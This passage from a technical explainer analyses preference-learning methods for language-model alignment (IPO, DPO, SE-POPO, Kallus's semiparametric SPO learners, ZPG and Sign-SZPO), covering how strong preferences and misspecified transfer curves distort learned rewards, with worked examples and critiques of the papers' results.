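*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that IPO's fixed target can also leave a pair in the wrong order. Suppose the original model is 1,000 times as likely to give the losing response as the winning one. With β = 0.1, IPO's target is to raise the winner's log-odds by 5, which multiplies its odds by 148 and leaves the loser almost seven times as likely. Reversing the order would require a β below 0.072. Whether this is a fault depends on how much one trusts the original model, since the penalty is meant to limit how far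 training moves away from it.

IPO's optimum also depends on μ. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO to study the effects of sampling because this optimum is an explicit function of the preferences, μ and the original model. Although IPO prevents runaway reward gaps, it barely separates strong responses when μ consists almost entirely of weak ones, because the strong responses all win nearly every comparison. In the earlier example, the responses with utilities of 5 and 4 had win rates only 1.1 percentage points apart against an opponent with utility 0. With β = 0.1, IPO would multiply the original model's odds of the better response over the other by only 1.12.

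### Small changes in strong preferences

Strong preferences also make a model's predictions about other pairs unstable. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, consider a dataset that compares A with C and B with C but never A with B. Suppose A beats C 99% of the time and B beats C 98% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats B 67% of the time. If a trained model instead learns 99.99% for A over C, the implied figure rises to 99.5%, and if it learns 98.01%, the figure falls to 50%. (The paper prints 96% for the higher figure, but its own formula gives 99.5%.)

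This may seem to contradict the Lipschitz condition, which says that ρ can't turn a small change into a large one. But ρ only goes from gaps to probabilities. To predict A against B, we must first convert the observed probabilities into gaps, which uses the inverse of ρ. We then add the gaps and convert the result back into a probability. The inverse has slope 1/ρ′, which is huge where ρ is flat, so by the chain rule

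change in P(A, B) per unit change in P(A, C) = ρ′(gap between A and B) / ρ′(gap between A and C).

In the example, this ratio is 0.22/0.0099, or about 22. If all the gaps stay within the utility range, it can't exceed the slope ratio κ. Without a limit on the range, it can be arbitrarily large, as Xu and Kankanhalli prove for curves that flatten out towards 0 and 1.

Whether the initial change was small is debatable. Going from 99% to 99.99% moves the probability by about one percentage point, but C now wins once in 10,000 comparisons instead of once in 100. In 300 comparisons, C would have a 95% chance of winning at least once at 99%, and a 3% chance at 99.99%. The instability is a concern mainly because preference datasets rarely contain 300 judgements of a pair, and because training can greatly change the reward gap with little effect on the loss when the predicted preference is already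 near-certain.

Large amplification also occurs only at extreme probabilities. By the paper's formula, if the two known probabilities were drawn uniformly at random, the amplification would exceed 2 in 7.4% of cases and 10 in 0.3%. Probabilities in real datasets aren't spread evenly, and datasets with many clear-cut refusals or factual errors will have more pairs near the extremes.

To see whether trained language models behave this way, Xu and Kankanhalli used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. In every dataset, one animal beat a second 99% of the time. The second animal's win rate over a third varied across datasets from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and the data never compared the first with the third. The researchers trained on each dataset three times and asked each model about its preferences 200 times. The models' answers jumped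 from nearly always naming one animal to nearly always naming the other after comparatively small changes in the data.

Some of the jumps fell outside the range where the theory predicts strong amplification. The researchers tentatively attribute these to the model's existing biases and to optimisation difficulties. Another possible explanation is that DPO, at its optimum, raises the odds in the data to the power 1/β. With β = 0.1 and an unbiased starting point, moving a training preference from 45% to 55% would move the model's preference from 12% to 88%, even though neither training preference is near-certain.

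Xu and Kankanhalli suggest asking people to rank three or more options. They show that the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, has smaller regions of high sensitivity. But the probability of a complete ranking is a product of several factors below 1, so it can change less to begin with. The theorem doesn't show that rankings give more accurate utilities than pairwise comparisons, and rankings take longer to collect.

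### Choosing opponents to avoid the exponential factor

Saturation explains why many guarantees for RLHF contain a factor that grows exponentially with the reward range, B. Their proofs typically turn errors in preference probabilities into reward errors by dividing by λ, which is about e^(−B) for the logistic function.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, study online RLHF, in which people compare new responses during training. They report that every earlier bound for this setting under the Bradley–Terry model had the exponential factor, and that earlier work had conjectured it might be unavoidable. They argue that the factor reflects a real weakness in methods that keep comparing their responses with poor ones. The table uses a best response with utility 10 and a candidate with utility 9.

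| Opponent's utility | Candidate wins | Best response wins | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.988% | 99.995% | 0.008 points |
| 5 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points |
| 8 | 73% | 88% | 15 points |
| 9 | 50% | 73% | 23 points |

The candidate wins almost every comparison against the weakest opponent, so the learner has little reason to keep searching. A lemma in the paper shows how a stronger opponent helps. If the candidate's reward is at most 1 unit higher than its opponent's, its shortfall from the best response is at most 20B times the difference between the best response's and the candidate's win rates against that opponent, where B is the reward range. This factor is proportional to B rather than exponential in it.

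No good opponent is available at the start, so the algorithm, SE-POPO, builds one in stages. It begins with the original language model as the opponent and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a prompt, take one response from the current model and one from the opponent, and ask a person which is better.
2. Retrain the current model on all comparisons from this stage, using the DPO loss plus a bonus for models that predict a high win rate against the opponent. The bonus encourages the model to try responses that might be good but that the data haven't yet ruled out.
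3. After T rounds, mix the models from all the rounds in equal shares, make the mixture the new opponent, and start the next stage.

Each stage only has to find a model that clearly beats its opponent. If the best response is far better than the opponent, it wins against the opponent nearly every time. A model with a similar win rate must also be better than the opponent by a fixed amount. About B stages are therefore enough to bring the opponent close to the best response, where the lemma applies. Measuring a large utility gap through intermediate options gives a similar saving, but SE-POPO has to discover the intermediate responses as it goes.

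The number of comparisons needed to come within ε of the best average reward is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

dB⁷ln(N/δ)/ε²,

where N is the number of candidate reward functions and d is the number of features. The seventh power is steep. Ignoring constants, B⁷ is larger than e^B for ranges from about 2 up to 21, and at a gap of 21 the worse response wins less than once in a billion comparisons. Against an older bound that grew as e^(2B), the new one would be smaller from a range of about 7. So the theorem settles whether exponential growth is unavoidable, but it doesn't guarantee savings at moderate ranges.

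It also rests on strong assumptions. People must choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, and the true reward must be among the candidates. The main theorem assumes each preference probability is a weighted sum of d known features of the pair. A logistic model with linear rewards generally doesn't satisfy this, though an appendix covers more general classes. The drift penalty β must shrink towards zero as T grows. The original model must also give good responses often enough that the KL divergence from the best policy to it isn't large. If the only good response has a probability of one in a million under the original model, that divergence is 13.8.

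For the experiments, Chen and colleagues simplified the bonus so that it lowers the probability of the opponent's responses, which avoids slow sampling during training. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds, using a reward model in place of human judges. They compared their method with iterative DPO, which has no bonus, and XPO, which adds a bonus based on reward.

| After three rounds | DPO | XPO | SE-POPO |
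|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, prompts like those in training | 72.4% | 73.0% | 73.3% |
| Win rate, AlpacaEval prompts | 91.3% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 with a different judge, adjusted for length | 36.1 | 38.2 | 40.1 |
| Average response length | 2,257 | 2,346 | 2,358 |

SE-POPO leads in every row that measures quality, but its lead over XPO is less than one percentage point with the judge used in training. Some of its win-rate lead over DPO may come from longer answers.

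A separate test of the choice of opponent gives stronger evidence. The researchers ran iterative DPO in two ways, with both responses drawn from the current model or with one from the current model and one from the original. After three rounds, the trained models beat the original model 91% and 89% of the time respectively. Their average rewards differed much more, at −0.02 and −2.63. (The paper's table swaps these two rewards, which contradicts its text and its main results.) Saturation would produce this pattern, because a model that already beats a weak opponent most of the time can raise its win rate only slightly by improving further. The ordinary DPO baseline already compared the current model's responses with each other, which may be why SE-POPO improved on it so little.

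Related guarantees can include the exponential factor implicitly. The regret bound in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (Feng and Fu, 2025) is polynomial in 1/λ. The paper gives 1/λ as 2 for the logistic function, but the function's slope never exceeds 1/4, so 1/λ is at least 4. In the paper's setting, total rewards can differ by up to H, the number of steps in a task, so 1/λ grows as e^H.

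Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, prove that regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of the number of rounds for a wide family of drift penalties. Their optimistic algorithm compares the current model with the previous one, so the opponent also improves during training. But they assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, where 1/λ is only about 5, so the result doesn't cover large reward ranges. Their regret also includes the drift penalty, whereas Chen and colleagues measure reward alone.

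### Clipping, regularisation, smoothing and closer comparisons

Developers can also keep gaps finite by changing how they fit the data. Clipping caps the gap at a chosen value. Regularisation adds a penalty for large gaps. Label smoothing treats each choice as slightly uncertain, for example as 95% for the winner and 5% for the loser. The table gives the fitted gap for an isolated pair.

| Method | 1 win in 1 | 100 wins in 100 | 80 wins in 100 |
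|---|---|---|---|
| No change | infinite | infinite | 1.39 |
| Gap capped at 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.39 |
| Penalty of 0.05z² | 1.6 | 5.2 | 1.38 |
| Label smoothing of 5% | 2.9 | 2.9 | 1.21 |

Of the three methods, only the penalty distinguishes one win from a hundred. Clipping does not change moderate preferences, but it treats a single judgement as strong evidence. Label smoothing shrinks every gap, whereas the correction for random answers described earlier widens the fitted gaps by attributing some upsets to carelessness.

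In DPO, label smoothing restores some of β's influence because it limits the change in log-odds for such a pair to 2.9/β. With β = 10, the odds change by a factor of at most about 1.3. With β = 0.1, they can still change by a factor of about six trillion, compared with 148 under IPO, so a finite gap doesn't guarantee a small drift.

Smoothing also stabilises predictions for other pairs. In Xu and Kankanhalli's example, the implied preference for A over B ranged from 50% to 99.5% across three datasets. With 5% smoothing, the range narrows to 50% to 58%. But if A does beat C 99.99% of the time and the Bradley–Terry model holds, the true probability that A beats B is 99.5%, and the smoothed prediction is far too low. Xu and Kankanhalli describe this as a choice between modelling strong preferences faithfully and making the model robust. They suggest accepting the instability in models that only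 suppress unsafe behaviour in a narrow domain, and weakening strong preferences in general-purpose models.

Comparing closer responses avoids that choice because it supplies the missing information. A hundred direct comparisons of A with B would estimate the preference with a standard error of at most five percentage points, without any inference through C. Regularisation is still needed, because a pair judged by only one person is unanimous however close the responses are. A learner that compares only good responses also learns little about how bad the others are, which matters if later training can produce them.

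Chen and colleagues give questions with a unique correct solution as an example of heavily skewed preferences. If all the wrong answers to such a question are about equally bad, there is no answer of intermediate quality to compare with the correct one. The learner then can't measure the reward gap accurately, but it doesn't need to if the goal is only to find the best answer.

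## Learning when the transfer function is unknown or wrong

Every method so far that turns win rates into utility gaps needs to know ρ, and developers usually assume it is logistic. Suppose people's choices do reflect a scalar utility, but ρ has some other shape.

### How the wrong curve distorts utilities

Suppose the true transfer function is linear, ρ(z) = (1 + z)/2, and a developer with unlimited data fits the Bradley–Terry model to each pair.

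| True gap | Win rate | Fitted logistic gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 0.85 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 2.20 |

The largest true gap is four times the smallest, but the largest fitted gap is 5.4 times the smallest. As with the classifier's rewards earlier, no single drift penalty can correct gaps that are wrong by different factors.

The options in this table are still ranked correctly. The ranking also stays correct if each option has its own free score and people compare all pairs equally often. The fit then ranks options by Borda score, which is higher for options with higher utility because they have a better chance against every rival, whatever the shape of ρ.

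Uneven comparisons remove this protection. Suppose options A, B, C and D have utilities 0.8, 0.9, 0.45 and 0, and people compare only A with D, B with C, and C with D. A beats D 90% of the time, and the better option wins 72.5% of the time in the other two pairs. The logistic fit puts A 2.20 above D, B 0.97 above C, and C 0.97 above D, so B is 1.94 above D. The model therefore ranks A over B and predicts that A would win 56% of their comparisons, when B would win 55%. More data on the same pairs would make us more confident in the wrong ranking. The model also fits all three win rates perfectly, so no test on these pairs could reveal the mistake.

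A restricted class of reward functions can cause the same reversal. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and clarity, with true weights of 0.8 and 0.45, and each training pair differs by one unit of one feature. The fitted weights are 2.20 and 0.97, so the model scores one extra unit of accuracy above two extra units of clarity, although the clearer response's true reward is 0.1 higher. When the model has only two weights to adjust, comparing all pairs equally often doesn't guarantee the right order either.

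One exception is when the feature differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero. Given unlimited data, the fitted weights are then proportional to the true ones for any increasing ρ. In this case, any part of the fitted gap that is unrelated to the true gap acts as noise, which can only raise the logistic loss because the loss is convex. Real feature differences may be far from normal, though.

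### When the damage stays bounded

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study a broader version of the problem, in which the learner infers the reward from demonstrations, the actions a person takes while performing a task. The usual model gives each action a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry model. They ask whether a model close to the person's real behaviour must produce a reward close to the real one.

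In the worst case, a small error in the model of human behavior can lead to a large error in the learned reward. For any task with continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, one can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but for whom the fitted reward parameters have a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

Hong and colleagues give an example with one observed action, a number between 0 and 1. The person behaves as the model expects unless the reward parameter is below 0.001, when they become about a billion times as likely to choose an action in a tiny window around the observed one. If the window is narrow enough, this deviation barely changes the person's overall behaviour. But it makes the observed action overwhelming evidence that the parameter is below 0.001, which someone using the assumed model would miss. Hong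 and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the deviation has to occur exactly at the observed actions.

They also prove a reassuring result. Suppose the log-probability of every action curves downwards by at least c > 0 as a function of the reward parameters. Then

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence of the model from the person.

To see why, suppose the data is unlimited. The fitted parameters then minimize the loss under the assumed model, and the loss at the true parameters is higher by at most the model's KL divergence from the person. Because of the curvature, the loss rises by at least c/2 times the squared distance from the minimum, so the squared distance between the true and fitted parameters is at most 2/c times that divergence.

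For the pair with a true gap of 0.8, the logistic curve predicts 69% instead of 90%, a KL divergence of 0.126. Its curvature between the true and fitted gaps is at least 0.09, so by this argument the error is at most √(2 × 0.126/0.09), or 1.67. The actual error is 1.40. For logistic choices, c is the lower slope bound λ, so a flat curve magnifies mistakes about ρ as well as sampling noise. When the reward has several features, one comparison provides curvature only in the direction of its feature difference. The curvature condition must then hold for the average over the dataset, which again requires varied comparisons.

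Hong and colleagues tested the relationship on simulated people who overestimated their control over a random environment or undervalued distant rewards. They also trained a policy to imitate ten people playing the spacecraft-landing game Lunar Lander. The reward error fell as they moved the assumed model from near-optimal play towards this imitation policy, and small model errors never led to a badly wrong reward. But the only unknown in the reward in these tests was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. A reward model with billions of parameters has many more directions in which the curvature could be small.

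A bounded error can also be large. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared several kinds of irrational behaviour and found that the kind of irrationality mattered much less than whether the learner knew about it. In one example, a short-sighted person heads for a nearby reward because they can't see a more distant one. A learner that assumes the standard model concludes that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

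### What win rates reveal without a known curve

If ρ is increasing but otherwise unknown, a win rate above 50% still shows which option has the higher utility. If the same ρ applies to every pair, a higher win rate also means a larger utility gap, but we can't tell how much larger. In the example with four options, A's lead over D is larger than B's lead over C and larger than C's lead over D. A has a higher utility than B only if A's lead over D is larger than the other two leads combined, which the three win rates don't determine. The logistic assumption produced an order for A and B that happened to be wrong. Comparing A with B directly would show which has the higher utility.

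Equal win rates are especially informative because they identify equal utility gaps. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, B's utility is halfway between A's and C's. If A beats C 68% of the time, then ρ reaches 68% at twice the gap where it reaches 60%. (The logistic curve would reach 69%.) More options at the same spacing give the value of ρ at larger multiples of this gap, and options between them give it at fractions of the gap. With enough linked options, the win rates determine every utility up to a shift and a scale, along with the shape of ρ.

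Comparisons among a short list of items give only inequalities. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, B's utility is closer to A's than to C's, but it could be anywhere in the upper half of the interval from C's utility to A's.

Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, states a general condition for identification. Suppose two reward functions explain the same preferences, each with its own increasing curve. Some increasing function m must then convert the gaps of one into the gaps of the other. For any three responses to a prompt, the gap between the first and the last is the sum of the two gaps in between, and this holds for both reward functions. So

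m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

The only increasing functions with this property have the form m(u) = au, so the two reward functions can differ only in scale and in a constant for each prompt. If each prompt has only two possible responses, the equation never arises, and m can be any increasing function. The proof also needs enough variety for every gap in the range to occur next to every sufficiently small gap. A dataset need not contain all three comparisons within a triple, but the process that generates the pairs must be able to produce them.

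### From the optimal policy to a single index

Kallus uses this condition to train a policy without estimating a reward model or assuming a particular ρ. The goal is the policy with the highest average reward among those whose KL divergence from the original model stays within a fixed budget. (The theory covers other measures of divergence too.) If the budget is small enough to matter, the optimal policy π* has the same form as under a drift penalty β, with β set to whatever value uses up the budget. As in the derivation of DPO, the reward gap between two responses is then βt, where

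t = ln(π*(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − ln(π*(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)).

The probability of preferring y₁ is therefore Ψ(t) = ρ(βt), where Ψ is an unknown increasing function. Econometricians call this a single-index model because the prompt and the two responses affect the choice only through one number, the index t. DPO fits the same index but assumes Ψ is logistic.

The comparisons can't determine the scale of t, just as they can't determine the unit of utility, but the KL budget can. After training, one multiplies the changes in log-probability by a common factor and renormalises, choosing the factor so that the policy uses exactly the budget. Learning the index up to scale is therefore enough to find the optimal policy.

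### Three ways to fit the index

Kallus develops three learners, which handle the unknown curve by profiling, orthogonalising and ranking.

Profiled SPO (PSPO) finds, for each candidate policy, the increasing curve that makes the observed choices most likely, then selects the policy with the highest likelihood. The curve is easy to find by sorting the comparisons by their index, writing 1 if y₁ won and 0 if it lost, and averaging neighbouring results wherever the win rate falls as the index rises. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. Choosing the policy is harder because a small change to it can reorder the comparisons and change the curve abruptly. Kallus proves that PSPO converges to the optimal policy but gives no rate.

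Orthogonalised SPO (OSPO) instead estimates the win rate at each index by averaging the results of comparisons with a similar index, and uses this estimate in the likelihood in place of ρ. At the true index, small errors in the estimated curve have no first-order effect on the fit. Their effect shrinks roughly as their square, so an error of 0.1 has an effect of order 0.01. But since the estimated curve doesn't have to increase, the likelihood is the same for an index and its negative, and choosing the wrong sign would train the policy to minimise reward. A check on separate data prevents this, because the index with the correct sign rises with the chance of winning.

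Ranking SPO (RSPO) avoids estimating the curve by using comparisons two at a time. For a symmetric ρ, let s be the index of the winner over the loser, which is negative if the policy ranks the pair the wrong way round. For two comparisons i and j, RSPO tries to make sᵢ + sⱼ positive. The sum is positive whenever the policy ranks both pairs correctly. If it ranks one incorrectly, the sum is positive only if that error is smaller than the lead in the other pair. The method therefore favours policies whose disagreements with people occur at small gaps, which means it uses information about gap sizes that counting correct pairs would miss.

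In practice, Kallus replaces the yes-or-no test with the smooth loss ln(1 + e^(−(sᵢ + sⱼ))). This is DPO's loss applied to pairs of comparisons, and it reintroduces the logistic function. The convergence theorem covers only the yes-or-no version.

For policy classes of limited complexity, the error of both OSPO and RSPO shrinks as 1/√n with n comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. For richer classes, their rates differ. In one case that Kallus works out, the guaranteed error shrinks as n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO, so halving it would take 16 times as much data with OSPO and 4,096 times as much with RSPO.

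All three guarantees assume that the policy class contains the optimal policy. If it doesn't, each learner can at best approach its own closest approximation to that policy, and these approximations may differ. The rates for OSPO and RSPO also require a stronger identification condition: two indices that nearly explain the same choices must be nearly proportional.

### Experiments with a deliberately wrong curve

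Kallus tested the learners on simulated choices from the curve

ρ(u) = σ(4(u − s))/2 + σ(4(u + s))/2,

where σ is the logistic function. With s = 0 the curve is logistic. As s grows, a flat stretch opens up around zero, as if people ignored small differences and reacted sharply to larger ones.

| Gap u | Win rate, s = 0 | Win rate, s = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 51% |
| 1 | 98% | 56% |
| 1.5 | 99.8% | 75% |
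| 2 | 99.97% | 94% |

In the synthetic experiment, a small neural network took 20 random numbers as input and chose one of ten actions. Each method trained on 1,000 comparisons, and Kallus repeated the test 1,000 times with a KL budget of 0.2. All the methods did well when the curve was logistic. As s rose to 1.5, DPO's average reward fell. RSPO still did well under small departures from the logistic curve but then fell too, which Kallus attributes to its logistic loss. OSPO did best throughout, while PSPO scored lower but changed little with s.

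The other experiment used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, and 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. A separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, provided the "true" rewards. Kallus drew two responses to each prompt, scaled the reward differences to a variance of 1, and generated choices using the same family of curves. At a KL budget of 0.5, the methods again performed similarly under the logistic curve, and DPO again fell behind the others as the curve became less logistic. This time RSPO was the most stable of the new methods, while PSPO and OSPO were noisier.

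The results come from only four repetitions, and Kallus advises reading them qualitatively. The language-model versions of PSPO and OSPO also mixed 5% of a logistic curve into their estimates to keep training stable, so they still relied partly on the logistic assumption. The simulated curves are also severe. If reward differences are roughly normal, about two-thirds of them are smaller than 1, so at s = 1.5 most choices would be close to 50/50. The experiments show that a wrong curve can matter, but nobody has shown that human annotators' choices follow a curve like this one.

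### Improving a policy without a reward model

The formula for π* suits language models, where the next state is simply the text so far plus the new word. A robot that repeats the same action may end up somewhere different each time. For such problems, Zhang and Ying (2024), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, estimate how to improve the current policy directly from comparisons of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that it produces. Their method, ZPG, still needs a known ρ. With d adjustable parameters, each round goes as follows:

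1. Shift the parameters a small distance δ in a random direction v.
2. Generate N pairs of trajectories, one from the old policy and one from the shifted policy, and have M people compare each pair.
3. Convert each pair's vote share into a gap in return, the total reward of a trajectory, using the inverse of ρ. Average these gaps.
4. Multiply the average by d/δ, and move the parameters along v in proportion to the result. A negative result moves them backwards.

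ZPG needs many judgements of the same pair because the inverse of ρ is nonlinear, so pooling votes from different pairs before applying it would give the wrong average gap.

The proof requires the inverse of ρ to be Lipschitz, so λ must be positive over every possible gap in return. It treats 1/λ as a constant, but if choices are logistic and returns range from 0 to H, 1/λ again grows as e^H, reaching about 485 million at H = 20.

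Even without that factor, ZPG needs many queries. It searches for a policy at which the gradient of the average return is close to zero, which need not be the best policy. Bringing the gradient's norm below ε takes on the order of d⁸H³/ε¹⁰ judgements, ignoring logarithmic factors. Doubling the number of parameters, d, multiplies this bound by 256.

Zhang and Ying tested ZPG in a five-by-five grid where each move had a 40% chance of going the opposite way. Each update used 1,000 pairs of trajectories, with 1,000 simulated judges per pair. With logistic feedback, ZPG's final policy had an average return of 1.94, compared with 1.80 for PPO with a learned reward model and 1.71 for an online version of DPO. They then switched the judges to a Weibull curve, which isn't symmetric, so a trajectory whose return is higher by 1 wins 71% of the time in one position of the pair and 75% in the other.

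ZPG used the correct Weibull curve and scored 2.13. The other two methods still assumed a logistic curve and scored 1.72 and 1.69. Given the reported uncertainty of 0.09 on each figure, the wrong curve lowered their scores little, if at all.

### Using only the sign

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) does not require ρ to be known. It also shifts the policy in a random direction v, but it estimates only which policy is better, using a majority vote over N comparisons. It then moves the policy a fixed distance along v if the shifted policy wins, or in the opposite direction if it loses. Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent is similar, but it does not move the policy after a loss.

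For a small shift, the change in average return is approximately δ times the inner product of v with the gradient. Its sign shows whether moving along v raises or lowers the average return. If v has a standard normal distribution and the vote is always right, the average move is along the gradient, and its length doesn't depend on the gradient's size. The algorithm therefore reduces its step size over time instead of relying on the gradient to shrink.

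When returns are random, a majority vote can favor the worse policy. Suppose one policy always earns 1, while another earns 5 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise. The risky policy has the higher average, 2, but a judge who nearly always picks the higher return will prefer it only about 40% of the time. More votes would make the wrong result more certain. Sign-SZPO therefore shows the judge a batch of D trajectories from each policy and assumes that the judge compares the batches' average returns. With 25 trajectories in each batch, the risky policy wins about 98% of the time.

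Comparing batches reliably detects a difference in average return only above a threshold, which is at most of order H/√D, up to logarithmic factors. The shift δ must therefore be large enough to produce a detectable difference but small enough for the linear approximation to hold.

The proof assumes that ρ is increasing and symmetric, that its slope changes at a limited rate, and that the slope at zero, ρ′(0), is positive. It puts no lower bound on the slope at large gaps. Up to logarithmic factors, the average length of the gradient is at most of order

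√d(√(H/T) + 1/(√ρ′(0) N^(1/4)) + √(H/√D))

after T rounds. If we set each of the three terms equal to ε, the algorithm needs about d³H/(ρ′(0)²ε⁶) judgements, far fewer than ZPG's bound. But each judgement covers two batches of about d²H²/ε⁴ trajectories. For d = 100, H = 20 and ε = 1, that is four million trajectories per batch, even before constants. No person could compare such batches, and Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may struggle to combine the returns of a large batch.

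Their experiments on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, used only one pair of trajectories per update. All the methods started from a policy trained to imitate an expert. The feedback was either logistic or linear, and the methods that need a known ρ always assumed it was logistic. The table gives average final returns.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
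|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

Sign-SZPO lost about 50 points on each robot when the feedback became linear, while ZPG lost 388 and 248. Zhang and Ying attribute ZPG's decline to the wrong transfer function. That explanation is harder to accept because the evolution strategy lost 415 points on Hopper, even though it just keeps whichever policy the judge prefers and never uses ρ. Some of the declines may therefore come from linear feedback being less informative in these tasks.

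The comparison is also doubtful if each pair received a single judgement, because ZPG's vote share would then always have been 0 or 1. ZPG replaces these extremes with fixed values before inverting ρ, so its estimated gap would have varied only in sign. The two algorithms would then have differed mainly in step size, and comparing them would reveal little about the harm from inverting the wrong curve.

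### Slope conditions and their price

| Method | What it assumes about ρ | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Logistic | Distorted gaps, and sometimes the wrong order, if ρ has another shape |
| PSPO | Increasing | No guaranteed rate, and a loss that is hard to minimise |
| OSPO | Positive slope over the whole range, and win rates that vary smoothly with the index | An extra estimate of the curve, and a check of the sign |
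| RSPO | Slope between two positive bounds over the whole range | Slower guaranteed learning for rich policy classes |
| ZPG | Known, with a positive slope over the whole range | Many judgements of every pair |
| Sign-SZPO | Increasing and symmetric, with a positive slope at zero that changes at a limited rate | Large batches, and no information about the size of a gap |

Learning without knowing ρ therefore still requires a slope. OSPO and RSPO don't need to know λ, but constants in their error bounds depend on it. Sign-SZPO compares nearby policies, so it needs a slope only near zero, and its bound on the number of votes depends explicitly on that slope. A hundredfold fall in ρ′(0) raises the bound by a factor of 10,000. In Kallus's simulations, the slope at zero falls by about that much, from 1 to about 0.01, as s goes from 0 to 1.5. If the slope at zero vanishes, the bound no longer applies,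 but Saha and colleagues' method for concave utilities still works at a slower rate.

### When each pair has its own curve

These methods all also assume that one ρ applies to every pair. If annotators judge code more reliably than poetry, an 80% preference between two programs may reflect a smaller utility gap than a 70% preference between two poems. A single curve fitted to both kinds of comparison would then give the wrong utility gaps, however flexible it is.

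Kallus considers a weaker assumption, that the better response wins more than half the time in every pair but the curve can otherwise vary. Win rates then show only which response in each pair has higher utility, not by how much. If utility is a weighted sum of features and the pairs are varied enough, these orderings can still determine the weights up to scale, because any other weights would put some pairs in the wrong order. The standard estimator's error shrinks as n^(−1/3) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four times as much.

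Flexible reward functions are harder to identify because some gaps between rewards can grow and others shrink without reversing the order of any pair. Kallus doubts that the signs of these gaps alone can identify the optimal policy when the class of reward functions is this flexible. A reward fitted this way could still be used for best-of-n sampling, but training on it could produce a different policy than the true rewards would.
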